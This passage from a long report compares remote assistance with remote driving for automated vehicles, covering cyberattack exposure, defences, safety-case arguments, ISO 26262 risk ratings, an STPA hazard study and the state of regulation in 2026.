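| Point of attack | What an attacker could change | Vehicles within reach | What the self-driving car could refuse | What the remotely driven car could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | What the car or its remote driver sees | Those passing one place | Readings that its other sensors contradict | Nothing, though the driver may notice |
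| Software updates | Any function, including the safety limits | The whole fleet | Updates without a valid digital signature | The same |
| Radio link | The timing and arrival of messages, and their content if they are unprotected | Those near the transmitter | Forged messages, and it can drive without the link | Forged messages, but it still loses its driver |
| One staff account or workstation | Advice or driving commands | Usually one at a time | Advice that its sensors contradict | Commands beyond fixed limits, such as a top speed |
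| Central servers | Routes, commands and settings | The whole fleet | Unsafe paths, but perhaps not an order to stop | Commands beyond fixed limits |

Attacks on sensors are the most local. A bright light can dazzle a camera, and an altered road sign can mislead the software that reads it. Lidar and radar help when a camera is dazzled, but they cannot read signs. All the cars in a fleet run similar software, so a sign that misleads one will probably mislead the next. A remote driver is more likely to notice an altered sign, but relies on the cameras alone and may see nothing useful if they are dazzled.

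An attack through software updates could reach much further. A car normally checks an update's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This check blocks a stranger's software, but not a malicious update with a genuine signature. Waymo's urgent school-bus update reached 3,067 cars in 12 days. Somebody who controlled the update system could send malicious software the same way, and could replace the software that is supposed to reject dangerous advice. Releasing updates to a few cars first would limit the damage but would also delay urgent repairs.

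### Why steering commands carry more risk than advice

A self-driving car waiting at roadworks needs only one answer from the control centre, and the ADS can check a suggested path before the car moves. In remote driving, the control centre may send 50 commands a second, and the car has to carry them out almost at once. A command to turn sharply left could come from an attacker or from a driver avoiding a child, and a car that cannot interpret the scene cannot tell which.

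Shared control narrows the difference between the two kinds of vehicle. But if remote drivers can dismiss false obstacle detections, an attacker with a driver's account could dismiss correct ones.

The simplest protection is to leave out the remote steering interface. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks have no function for remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither staff nor outsiders can use one. This protection lasts only as long as the truck's software stays as Aurora built it, so it depends on secure updates.

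An ADS can also obey a harmful command while driving correctly. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its remote staff can unlock the doors, reboot systems and change the destination. A false destination would take a passenger to the wrong place, and a check for obstacles on the way would not detect it.

Even an interface limited to advice leaves some risk. In Austin, an assistant's mistaken "No" sent a Waymo past a school bus. A dishonest assistant could have given the same answer, and the ADS would presumably have accepted it. Honest assistants make such mistakes occasionally, but an attacker could give a wrong answer whenever the car has little other evidence.

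### From one Jeep to whole customer databases

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over functions of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away, through the mobile connection of its entertainment system. They cut its power while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had no ADS, but a weakness in a minor system let the researchers reach its controls.

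Most of the more recent cases begin at a company's servers. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes a flaw that gave two researchers access to every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. An attacker who knew only a licence plate, for example, could have located, unlocked, started or stopped the car. The researchers got in through a website for Subaru's staff. ThaiCERT's *A vulnerability in Subaru Starlink allows remote hacking of vehicles* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, explains that they could reset employees' passwords without proving who they were. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the researchers' report in November 2024.

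The same two people found a similar problem at two other carmakers in early 2026. In *Hacking Two Automakers*, Shah and Curry (2026) report that they gained control of the servers that handled customers' logins. They could then create a valid session for any customer those servers managed and, like the owner's app, locate a connected car, lock or unlock its doors, and start or stop its engine. They tested the full method only on American accounts and vehicles. Both companies closed the gap in about two hours. *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the failures included administrator credentials written into the software and visible to users.

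A dealer's account can also be enough to unlock a car remotely. CyberInsider's *Web portal flaws allowed hackers to remotely unlock cars across the U.S.* describes flaws in a carmaker's website for its dealers. Eaton Zveare presented them at a security conference in 2025. The site was open only to invited users and required a second proof of identity at login, but it did not check the invitations properly. The flaws could have exposed more than 1,000 dealers' systems and allowed an outsider to unlock cars.

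Researchers found and reported all of these flaws. Criminals or other hostile groups have also attacked vehicle services. In late January 2026, an attack hit a Russian company that provides car alarms and remote access. *Control Plane Under Attack* (Levi, 2026) reports that some drivers could not get into their cars and some cars would not start.

None of these cases involved a robotaxi, and none of the accounts describes anyone steering a car, but the cases show that an attacker need not break into vehicles one by one. By contrast, UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers are at higher risk of theft* (2026) describes a weakness in at least 2.2 million cars that lets thieves unlock or immobilise them over Bluetooth. Because Bluetooth has a short range, a thief has to be near each car.

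Two sets of figures also point to the servers. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) counts 494 publicly reported attacks on connected vehicles and related services in 2025. About 67% of them were on cloud systems and telematics, the equipment that exchanges data with the car. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports a Swedish university study in which more than a third of the flaws in connected-car software came from outside apps, websites and cloud services. The percentages differ partly because one is a share of attacks and the other a share of flaws. Neither shows how often an attack could have affected a car's movement.

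### When the safe stop becomes the harm

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise. Encryption is no defence, because the jammer does not need to read or forge any messages. The car treats jamming as an ordinary loss of connection and responds as its designers chose for that event.

If an attacker jams the link to a remotely driven car that has no ADS, the car brakes, so the attacker has some control over where it stops. The rear-end collision rates that Brettin and colleagues simulated are averages over ordinary traffic. An attacker who could see the road could make a collision far more likely than that by waiting until another vehicle was following too closely to stop in time. Slowing gently or pulling over under onboard control would help, but the attacker would still end the trip.

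A self-driving car can cope better with a lost connection, but how it responds still matters. Motional and Nuro told the senator that their vehicles go to a safe state if they lose the connection. Waymo said its cars can keep driving to find a suitable place to pull over. Each stop might be safe by itself, but a jammer beside a busy road could make one car after another pull over until no space was left.

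Letting cars keep driving for a while after they lose their connection would make the fleet harder to disrupt. At 30 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in a minute, which may take it out of a small jammer's range. But while disconnected, the car cannot receive a genuine order to stop, such as one sent because engineers have just found a dangerous fault. A time limit on driving without contact is a compromise between the two risks.

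Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the underlying problem in *To Make a Robot Secure* by attacking the Raven II, a surgical research robot that a person operates over a network. Its software stopped the whole robot if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. A single false command of this kind triggered the emergency stop. By repeating it, the researchers could keep anyone from restarting the robot, which would have made an operation impossible.

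The robot accepted commands from any source, so checking the sender would have prevented this attack. A car would make an equivalent mistake if it stopped whenever it received an invalid command. The car should discard that command and keep following genuine ones for as long as they arrive.

Checking the sender does not help if the attacker only delays messages, because a delayed message still carries valid proof of its origin. In another test, Bonaci and colleagues added random delays of 100 to 500 milliseconds to messages in each direction. One participant, who had moved three rubber blocks in 40 seconds without interference, needed 361 seconds with it. A remote driver would also struggle with a delay that keeps changing, although the participants were engineering students, not surgeons, and moving blocks is very different from driving.

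Attacks on servers can also trigger a fail-safe response. In March 2026, an attack disrupted Intoxalock, whose devices stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. According to daily.dev's *Connected Vehicle Cyberattack Exposes Hidden Risks*, the devices locked when they could not reach the company's servers, even if the driver had passed. Locking is a reasonable response to a missing test result, but it let an attack on one company stop hundreds of drivers across 46 American states from starting their cars. The experts cited by daily.dev recommend a local fallback, much as Brettin and colleagues do for remotely driven cars.

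Customers can also disrupt a fleet without breaking into any system. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) describes a prank in which 50 people each ordered a car to the same dead end. The cars blocked one another, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Every order was genuine, so the useful defence is a limit on how many cars the company sends to one street. A similar limit would slow down an intruder who had taken over the dispatch system, provided that the intruder could not change it.

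### Defences and how they fail

An authenticated command carries cryptographic proof of where it came from. May Mobility's letter describes certificates that verify both ends of the connection, and controls that reject expired or unauthorised commands. Expiry is especially important for remote driving, because a genuine steering command could be dangerous if someone recorded it and resent it a minute later.

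The extra computing load is small. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the Raven's data, this used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and no noticeable processing power. They worried that encrypting video would slow it down too much, but Tesla now encrypts the video that its remote staff use. However, authentication shows only which account or machine sent a command. Shah and Curry could create valid sessions, so authentication would not have stopped a car from accepting the commands that followed.

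Operator authentication is meant to confirm that the right person is using the account. Tesla and Waymo require a hardware-based proof of identity as well as a login, so a stolen password is not enough to gain access. These checks do not stop an employee who means harm, or an intruder who takes over after an employee has logged in.

*Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes software that repeatedly checks who is operating a machine. It learned how each operator moves, then tried to recognise the person from one second of movement. It was right 70% of the time with 10 people in a virtual-reality task, and 81% of the time on recordings from a surgical robot. A remote driver's steering might be just as distinctive. But if the software failed to recognise a genuine driver in 30% of its one-second checks,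 it would raise 18 false alarms a minute. A car could not stop for each one, although combining many seconds of data should reduce the errors. The method would work less well for a remote assistant, because a click on "No" reveals very little about who made it.

The principle of least privilege gives each account only the powers its user needs. A Waymo assistant's account allows only the tasks that person has passed a test for, and a separate system that assistants cannot access enforces this limit. Tesla's staff can connect only to a car that the company's software has assigned to them. Motional's assistants cannot see or hear inside the cabin. These restrictions should keep a stolen account from reaching more than a few cars. Without such restrictions, one employee's access to Subaru's staff website covered every car in three countries. Somebody still has to administer the restrictions,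 and that person's account is more valuable to steal.

Limits on remote driving work even when everything at the control centre has failed, but only if the car itself enforces them and the control centre cannot raise them. Tesla allows remote driving at no more than 10 mph, which should keep an intruder with a stolen account from taking control of a fast-moving car. A car at 35 mph has about 12 times as much kinetic energy as one at 10 mph, but 10 mph is still fast enough to injure a pedestrian badly.

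Logs are useful mainly after an attack. Aurora ties each recorded session to a user, and May Mobility stores its assistants' proposals in the vehicle's own log as well as at the centre. The vehicle's copy could reveal that an intruder had altered the centre's records. But it would be hard to tell malice from error, because a deliberately false "No" to a question about a school bus looks the same in the log as a mistaken one. Investigators might see a pattern if an employee gave many false answers, but not if the employee attacked only once.

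Vetting has a similar weakness. Several companies check their staff's criminal and driving records, which can exclude people with a bad record but cannot predict who will later accept a bribe or give in to a threat. Requiring two people to approve the few actions that affect a whole fleet, such as releasing an update, would probably add more protection than a stricter background check.

### What the standards require

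Hong explains that UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers in many markets to maintain a certified cybersecurity management system throughout a vehicle's life. A national authority assesses this system before approving a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer must identify the risks, including those from its suppliers, show how it has reduced them, test the protections, and keep monitoring for attacks once the vehicles are on the road. The regulation's list of threats includes staff who abuse their access and attacks on servers, so the manufacturer cannot limit its analysis to the vehicle.

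ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering work in more detail. Engineers list what needs protecting and how somebody might attack it, then rate each threat by the harm it could do and how feasible it is. They decide how to treat the risk, check that the treatment works, and repeat the analysis when they learn of new weaknesses. The standard does not prescribe a particular kind of encryption. It also does not set a target for failures per hour, as ISO 26262 does for hardware, because no one can calculate how often attackers will cause a failure.

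Certification is therefore evidence that a company follows a systematic process, but it does not show how many flaws remain in its cars. Tesla told the senator that its security framework is certified to ISO/SAE 21434. The United States does not apply Regulation 155. California requires companies to show that they can safely monitor, update and maintain their driverless fleets, and to comply with federal cybersecurity guidance.

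The speed of repairs may matter more in future. Louay Abdelkader of the software company QNX told Hong that AI has greatly shortened the time attackers need to find and exploit a weakness. The repair at the carmakers that Shah and Curry tested took just two hours, but it began only because the people who found the flaw reported it.

### The dispute over staff abroad

Of the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, only Waymo uses remote assistants overseas. In a letter to Waymo, his office warned that hostile actors could physically seize a foreign centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". It also argued that staff abroad may be subject to foreign laws instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. The senator wants all remote assistance centres to be in the United States. At the time, only Florida required this.

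Waymo's main reply is that the ADS stays in control and can reject guidance it assesses as unsafe, so an intruder at a control centre could not simply drive the car away. Waymo also restricts access to the centres, bans personal devices from the operations floor and monitors the company computers that staff use. Its specialist team for complex events works entirely in the United States. Waymo argues that having centres in several places makes the service harder to attack, because the others can take over if one fails.

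"Driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" is an exaggeration for Waymo's service as the company describes it. Perhaps 35 of its assistants are on duty in the Philippines at any time, so people who seized both centres there could answer only about 35 requests at once, all from cars that had asked for help. To command thousands of cars, they would have to take over the central systems. The attacks on Subaru and the two other carmakers did not require anyone to enter a building, so moving the assistants to Arizona would do little to prevent a similar one.

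The senator's argument is stronger on coercion and the law. A foreign government could pressure local staff or demand data from the contractors who help supervise them, and American investigators would have less power to intervene. In its letter, Waymo does not answer this point directly. It supports a US Commerce Department rule on foreign vehicle technology, but the rule targets China and Russia, not assistants in the Philippines. The company's case for redundancy is also incomplete, because centres in several American states could provide redundancy too.

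Location would matter much more if the staff were driving. Intruders who seized a remote-driving centre with 35 occupied desks would immediately control the steering and brakes of 35 moving cars, without waiting for any car to request help.

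## What a safety case must show for each design

A company cannot rule out signal jamming, tired drivers or faulty software, so it has to persuade others that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers set out the argument and evidence for this in a safety case.

### How the argument works

A safety case starts with one broad claim, such as "This car can carry passengers on these streets at up to 50 km/h without unreasonable risk." No test can settle a claim that broad, so engineers divide it into narrower ones until they can find evidence for each. For example, they might divide "The car stops safely if it loses its connection" into claims such as "The car detects every loss within 0.2 seconds", which they can check on a track.

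The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is often the weakest part. Suppose engineers cut the connection 500 times on a track and the car detects every loss. The usual 95% upper limit on the share of losses it misses is then 3 in 500, or 0.6%. At 1.8 losses an hour, the rate in the earlier example, the car could still miss one about every 93 hours. If the engineers only switched the link off abruptly, the test provides no evidence about whether the car detects a link that fades.

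A safety case must also give evidence for its assumptions. Brettin and colleagues argue that a company cannot assume its cars will rarely lose their connection unless it can guarantee that the link is available where they drive.

A safety case also needs constant revision. In September 2025, Waymo's new prediction software made its cars pass stopped school buses. Evidence from the previous release no longer applied, even though the cars, streets and buses were the same.

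Shi and colleagues give remote operation separate safety concepts for the vehicle, the network and the control centre. If a self-driving car is safe without the network and control centre, its safety case can treat them mainly as a way to keep trips going. A remotely driven car needs all three safety concepts and an argument that they work together. For example, the network team might accept connection gaps of up to a second while the vehicle team has programmed the car to brake after 0.3 seconds. Both teams would meet their own targets, but the car would brake in traffic whenever a gap lasted longer than 0.3 seconds.

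### The claims side by side

| Subject | Onboard driving | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ADS responds properly to whatever it can reasonably expect to meet in its ODD | Every driver on duty has the training, rest and local knowledge to drive safely from a desk |
| Faults | Backups take over sensing, computing, steering and braking | Backups cover steering, braking, cameras and the desk |
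| Link | The car stays safe without it | Delay stays within a limit, and the car slows or stops if it does not |
| Control room | A long queue for help does not put anyone in danger | A power cut, an evacuation or a shift change never leaves a moving car without a driver |
| Stopping | The ADS or a backup computer finds a suitable place | An onboard system stops the car safely without the driver |
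| Changes | Each software release keeps the behaviour that earlier evidence supports | New drivers, streets, desk software and network equipment do not invalidate the evidence |

For onboard driving, competence is the hardest claim to support, because it has to cover situations that nobody listed. Remote driving has an advantage because societies already accept a driving licence as evidence that a person can interpret a street, without testing them on every possible scene. But people earn their licences in the driver's seat, where they can feel the brakes and there is no delay. The Vay trainees needed an intervention every 290 km even after their first 200 km, so a licence alone would not show that a remote driver is competent.

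Stopping is the hardest claim for remote driving, because the evidence has to come from the car itself.

The safety case for a robotaxi service with remote assistance needs everything in the onboard column, plus a claim that wrong advice will not cause unacceptable harm. If the service hands over to remote drivers at roadworks, the safety case needs both columns and evidence that the handovers are safe, so adding a remote driver makes it longer.

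### What each standard contributes

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) quotes its definition of functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from such malfunctions. Under the standard, engineers rate each hazardous event and then develop the relevant parts with matching rigour. Because the standard applies to systems that manufacturers install in vehicles, such as steering motors, it fits a control room badly. A carmaker also cannot apply its development process to a public mobile network that somebody else built.

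ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and misuse that designers could foresee. Engineers applying it look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual row of cones, that turn a weakness in the design into dangerous behaviour. The delay and flat video picture in remote driving fit this approach. The remote driver fits less well, because driving is that person's role in the system, so braking late is not misuse.

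UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, lists the topics a safety case must address, including maintenance and software changes, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set an acceptable level of risk. It is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a car driven remotely for the whole trip falls outside its main purpose, though much of the checklist would still be useful.

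Two British guides deal directly with remote operation. BSI Flex 1886 covers the technical system, and BSI Flex 1887 covers human factors, such as the work and training of remote staff. Together they cover much of what the other standards leave out about the control room. But they are guidance, and according to Brettin and colleagues, BSI Flex 1886 leaves how a safety case should treat an unreliable connection as an open research question.

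The same paper finds a gap in SAE J3016. Under J3016, a fallback begins when a relevant part of the system fails or the car leaves its ODD. If the link fails after a remote driver has taken over outside the ODD, the second trigger cannot apply because the car is already outside. Loss of the link could count as a system failure, but J3016 refers such cases to a "failure mitigation strategy", gives stopping in the lane as an example, and places the subject outside its scope. A company could therefore use the standard's vocabulary correctly and still have no defined response to losing the link outside the ODD.

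### Connection loss in an urban lane

ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event on three scales. In simplified form, the classes are:

| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Generally controllable |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% could |
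| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of operating time | Under 90% could |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of operating time | – |

If any class is 0, the event needs no special rating. Otherwise, adding the three class numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A sum of 7 means automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest. A sum below 7 needs only ordinary quality management.

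The exposure class describes how often the car is in a situation, such as having a vehicle close behind, not how often the part fails. A company therefore cannot lower the rating by promising a better network, because the rating is set first and determines how rare dangerous failures must be.

Suppose a remotely driven car loses its link at 50 km/h on a city street and brakes firmly, with another vehicle behind it. Brettin and colleagues conclude that the severity is at least class 1 and that the collision is not generally controllable. They do not assign an exposure class or an ASIL, so the remaining ratings here are illustrative.

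In city traffic, somebody is probably following the car for more than 10% of its driving time, which is exposure class 4. In their simulation, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the simpler driver model, the following vehicle avoided a collision in 73% of scenes. If that is a fair guide to what drivers could do, controllability is class 3:

1 + 4 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B.

If the assumed reaction time is cut by half a second, to one second, the share that avoided a collision rises to 92%, controllability improves to class 2 and the rating falls to ASIL A. If the vehicle behind is a heavy truck, the severity could be class 3. Trucks might be behind the car only a few per cent of the time, which lowers exposure to class 3, but the three classes still add up to 9, or ASIL C.

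The street ahead can matter even more, because the car travels 28 metres while it brakes, with nobody steering. It could hit a cyclist or a person crossing, who has little chance of getting out of the way. With severity 3 and controllability 3, the rating is ASIL C if people are in or near the car's path for 1% to 10% of its driving time, and ASIL D if they are there more often.

ISO 26262 attaches these ratings to a safety goal, in this case "After losing its connection, the car stops without hitting anyone or causing a collision." If several events lead to the same goal, the strictest rating applies. Remote driving on this street would therefore need a stopping function developed to ASIL C or D. ISO 26262 warns against dividing the situation into narrow slices, such as a truck close behind in rain at dusk, until each slice is rare enough for a low rating.

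If the same car has an ADS that is driving when the link fails, its steering and braking do not change. Nobody is at risk of injury, so severity is class 0 and the link needs no ASIL. The strict rating applies elsewhere. Losing every onboard computer in city traffic could kill someone, happens in a situation the car is in most of the time, and leaves nobody able to control the car:

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D.

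Both designs therefore need an onboard system that meets a very strict requirement. In the self-driving car, this system drives all day, so the company discovers many of its weaknesses in ordinary use. The remotely driven car's onboard system may act only when the link fails.

If a self-driving car is designed to stop in its lane whenever it loses contact, the link needs the same analysis as in remote driving. The rating depends on what the car does after losing contact, whatever the company calls the design.

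Under ISO 21448, by contrast, Brettin and colleagues treat the lost link as the triggering condition and the specified braking as the hazardous behaviour. In an analysis limited to malfunctions, the same braking might count as a success because the car brakes as intended.

The company then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. One test is a positive risk balance, meaning that the vehicles reduce overall traffic risk. Brettin and colleagues think the balance could be negative, because human drivers rarely brake so hard for no visible reason and the resulting collisions would add to the existing ones. Their argument is convincing for the braking rule alone, but the balance for a whole service would also have to include any crashes that remote drivers prevent, for instance by replacing drunk drivers. Another test requires the company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.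 Its safety case would have to explain why a gentler stop or an onboard system that pulls over is not practicable, which is difficult when competitors' cars already pull over by themselves.

### The Munich analysis of remote driving

Engineers can only rate hazards they have thought of. *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) uses systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to search for hazards more systematically. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, in which a controller sends commands, receives feedback and acts on its model of the world. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every component works.

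The analysis has four steps. Hoffmann and Diermeyer first defined two losses, harm to people and damage to property, and four hazards that could lead to them: getting too close to an object, leaving the lane, breaking traffic law, and driving too fast or too sharply for the conditions. They then drew a diagram of who controls what, showing how commands pass from the remote driver through the desk to the car and how feedback returns.

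In the third step, they asked when each command could be unsafe. A driver might fail to brake, brake when braking is dangerous, brake too early or too late, or release the pedal too soon. They considered these errors in different contexts, such as a slippery curve or a vehicle close behind. They found 17 unsafe actions for the brake command alone.

The last step is to look for causes, and they found 27 for just one of the 17, a driver failing to brake for something in the lane ahead. The table groups these causes by where they arise.

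| Where the cause arises | Causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's knowledge, attention and training | 9 | The driver has switched to a different car and expects it to behave like the last one |
| What the camera can see | 3 | Dirt or water on the lens hides the object |
| Cameras, sensors and video compression | 6 | Compression makes the object hard to see |
| The mobile network | 3 | The car has no coverage |
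| The desk's software and screens | 6 | The software has the wrong camera position, so objects appear in the wrong place |

Only three of the 27 causes are in the network, although Hoffmann and Diermeyer call it one of the most critical parts of the system. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so one cause, such as a gap in coverage, could account for more failures than all the others together. The list is most useful in a safety case as a set of questions that each need an answer. The list grows quickly, but not in proportion to the number of unsafe actions, because the same causes recur. By the twelfth unsafe braking action, the numbering had reached only 38.

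The analysis is deliberately simple. It assumes direct control with a wheel and pedals, and leaves out existing safety measures so that they would not limit the search for better ones. It therefore covers the case where a remote driver brakes too hard with a vehicle behind, but not the case where the car does so by itself after losing the link. Adding an automatic stop to the diagram would introduce a second controller and raise new questions, such as what should happen if the link returns halfway through the stop while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

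Engineers can analyse onboard driving in the same way, and *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* applies STPA to fully automated vehicles. The controller is then software, and its model of the street takes the place of a human driver's beliefs. That model may have been wrong when the Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes.

### When a remote person counts as protection

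Companies often describe remote assistants as an extra layer of safety. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) calls them an "important redundancy mechanism" that can also introduce new risks. A safety case has to establish whether they provide redundancy or introduce risk in each situation.

A remote person can count as a protective layer only if that person learns of the danger in time, is available, gives the right answer, and can make the car act on it. The car must also stay safe until the answer arrives. The Cruise car could have done this by staying where it had stopped, but the Waymo in Santa Monica had no time to wait.

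Suppose, with invented numbers, that help is available for 99% of requests and right 98% of the time. It works in

0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97

of cases and fails in about 3%. If every failure would lead to a dangerous event, the layer reduces such events by a factor of about 33. If availability falls to 50%, help works in 49% of cases and fails in about half, so the same people with the same training reduce dangerous events only by a factor of two.

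Availability is likely to fall when the cars need help most, as it did in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose overloads occupy 1% of the hours in a year but produce 20% of the requests. Averaged over time, help is available 98.5% of the time and seems to fail in 3.5% of cases. Averaged over requests, it fails in

0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.51 ≈ 0.13,

or 13%, nearly four times as often. A safety case should therefore measure availability per request, and separately for the worst hours.

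It also matters whether the person can only stop the car or can also release it. Suppose the ADS wrongly decides to pass a stopped school bus once in 100 times, an assistant makes the same mistake once in 50, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree before the car moves, it passes wrongly once in 5,000 times. If either can release it, it passes wrongly about once in 34 times, three times as often as with the ADS alone, so the safety case should count the assistant as a new source of risk. If the ADS and the assistant share causes of error, requiring both to agree would prevent fewer mistakes than this calculation suggests.

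According to the senator's investigation report, a fully driverless car needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a backup driver at the wheel. This is because a backup driver can catch some failures of remote assistance.

A remote driver performs the driving task, so also counting them as protection against driving mistakes would count the same person twice in the safety case. That protection has to come from something else, such as automatic braking.

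### Choosing between assistance and remote driving

A company with an ADS has to choose what kind of remote help to add. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that it should base this choice on where its ADS gets stuck. They think robotaxi developers have mostly chosen remote assistance because it is easier to build. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, and he and Walter thank two other people at Vay for helping to shape the paper's findings.

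They consider a Level 4 truck that drives between depots, mostly on motorways, and divide its operating conditions into six layers.

| Layer | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Can cover any distance where lane markings are missing | Can resolve one spot at a time |
| Signs, signals, toll and weigh stations | Can take over before a difficult junction | Needs the truck to stop first, but is sufficient at weigh stations |
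| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | Clearly better | A last resort |
| Other road users | Usually too late to help | No meaningful help while traffic is moving |
| Weather and light | Better at driving in poor visibility | Better at changing the route before bad weather |
| Network | Needs a fast, stable link | Tolerates delays and short gaps |

The comparison shows that neither form of help can replace an ADS that handles ordinary traffic well. When a car suddenly pulls out, a handover takes too long, so the truck has to avoid the car without help.

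Hans and Walter report that their evaluation confirms their hypotheses, but the evaluation consists of reasoning about one kind of truck, with no trials or failure data. They give remote driving its biggest advantage at roadworks, and that advantage depends partly on a driver taking over while the truck is moving. They leave the safety of such handovers to future research. If the truck has to stop first, remote driving loses part of its advantage, though a driver could still guide the truck through a long stretch of cones more easily than an assistant could.

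The network layer also limits the advantage of remote driving at roadworks. A remote driver taking a truck through a closed lane needs a good link for the whole distance, and the truck needs a way to stop safely if the link fails while it is near workers. Remote assistance is slower, but the truck can wait between instructions, so it may be easier to defend in a safety case even where remote driving is more useful.

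### The rules in late 2026

Regulators differ in whether they ask for a safety case, and few of them treat remote driving as a subject of its own.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Level 4 law of 2021 and detailed ordinance of 2022 | In force |
| Germany | Remote-driving ordinance | In force since December 2025, for five years |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024, with the full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
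| United Kingdom | Law Commission's 2023 advice on remote driving | Advice, not law |
| United Nations | Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane-keeping systems | In force since 2021 |
| United Nations | Broader regulation on automated driving | Vote planned for June 2026, too late to take effect before 2027 |
| California | State permits for testing and deployment | In force, with police notices to companies from July 2026 |
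| United States | Federal vehicle safety standards | In force |
| United States | Federal bills on automated vehicles | Before Congress when last reported, between February and July 2026 |

German law separates the two designs most clearly. Its 2022 ordinance requires a Level 4 vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who, Hans and Walter note, does not have to monitor the driving continuously. The remote-driving ordinance instead sets requirements for the vehicle's owner and the remote driver, and limits driving to an approved area. According to Brettin and colleagues, the minimal risk manoeuvre in the remote-driving ordinance must be distinct from automatic emergency braking, which rules out the cheapest option of reusing that system. But the ordinance does not specify what the manoeuvre must achieve, so a car that simply brakes in its lane might comply.

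The British Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it makes a company, not a passenger, responsible for how the vehicle drives. For remote driving, the Law Commission recognised that a car that stops in its lane after losing its connection might be hit from behind. It recommended that operators address this risk in their safety case and left the solution to them. This is more flexible than a fixed technical rule, but it works only if the reviewer knows enough to reject an inadequate solution.

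The planned UN regulation combines a safety case, track and road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after approval. It covers automated driving systems, so a car controlled only by a remote driver would need separate rules.

California licenses companies in stages. It requires a driverless test vehicle to have a communication link to a remote operator who has a driving licence. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notices give regulators a record of unsafe behaviour that did not cause a crash, such as passing a school bus.

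Under American federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and do not have to submit a safety case. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercabs over these standards, and that Zoox had obtained a two-year exemption. Neither the investigation nor the exemption directly establishes whether the software drives well.

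According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. The agency has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

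Fixed tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, which is a long argument that only specialists can judge. But a manufacturer can prepare for a known test, and failures often come from situations nobody listed. Tests could set a minimum standard for handling school buses and roadworks, with a safety case for everything else. Tests of an ADS would not cover a remote driver's delay, training or working hours.

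Congress is considering several bills. The SELF DRIVE Act, listed as H.R. 7390 in a House Energy and Commerce Committee memo (2026), would create federal rules and limit what states and cities can regulate. It advanced 12 to 11 in February, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell had withdrawn as a sponsor and voted against it. In May, the committee considered a broader vehicle bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

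In describing a proposed federal framework for automated commercial vehicles, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that one agency regulates how trucks operate and NHTSA regulates how manufacturers design them. A remote truck driver's working hours would presumably fall under the first agency and the truck's emergency stop under NHTSA. A safety case has to consider the two together, because the emergency systems matter more when the driver is tired.

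The bill that would affect remote staff most directly is the least certain. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the bill, which covers remote assistants, in March, but it is unclear whether he has introduced it. Its announced subjects do not include what the car must do when the connection fails or the advice is wrong, and a rule on delay would not settle either question.

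## What crash and operating data show

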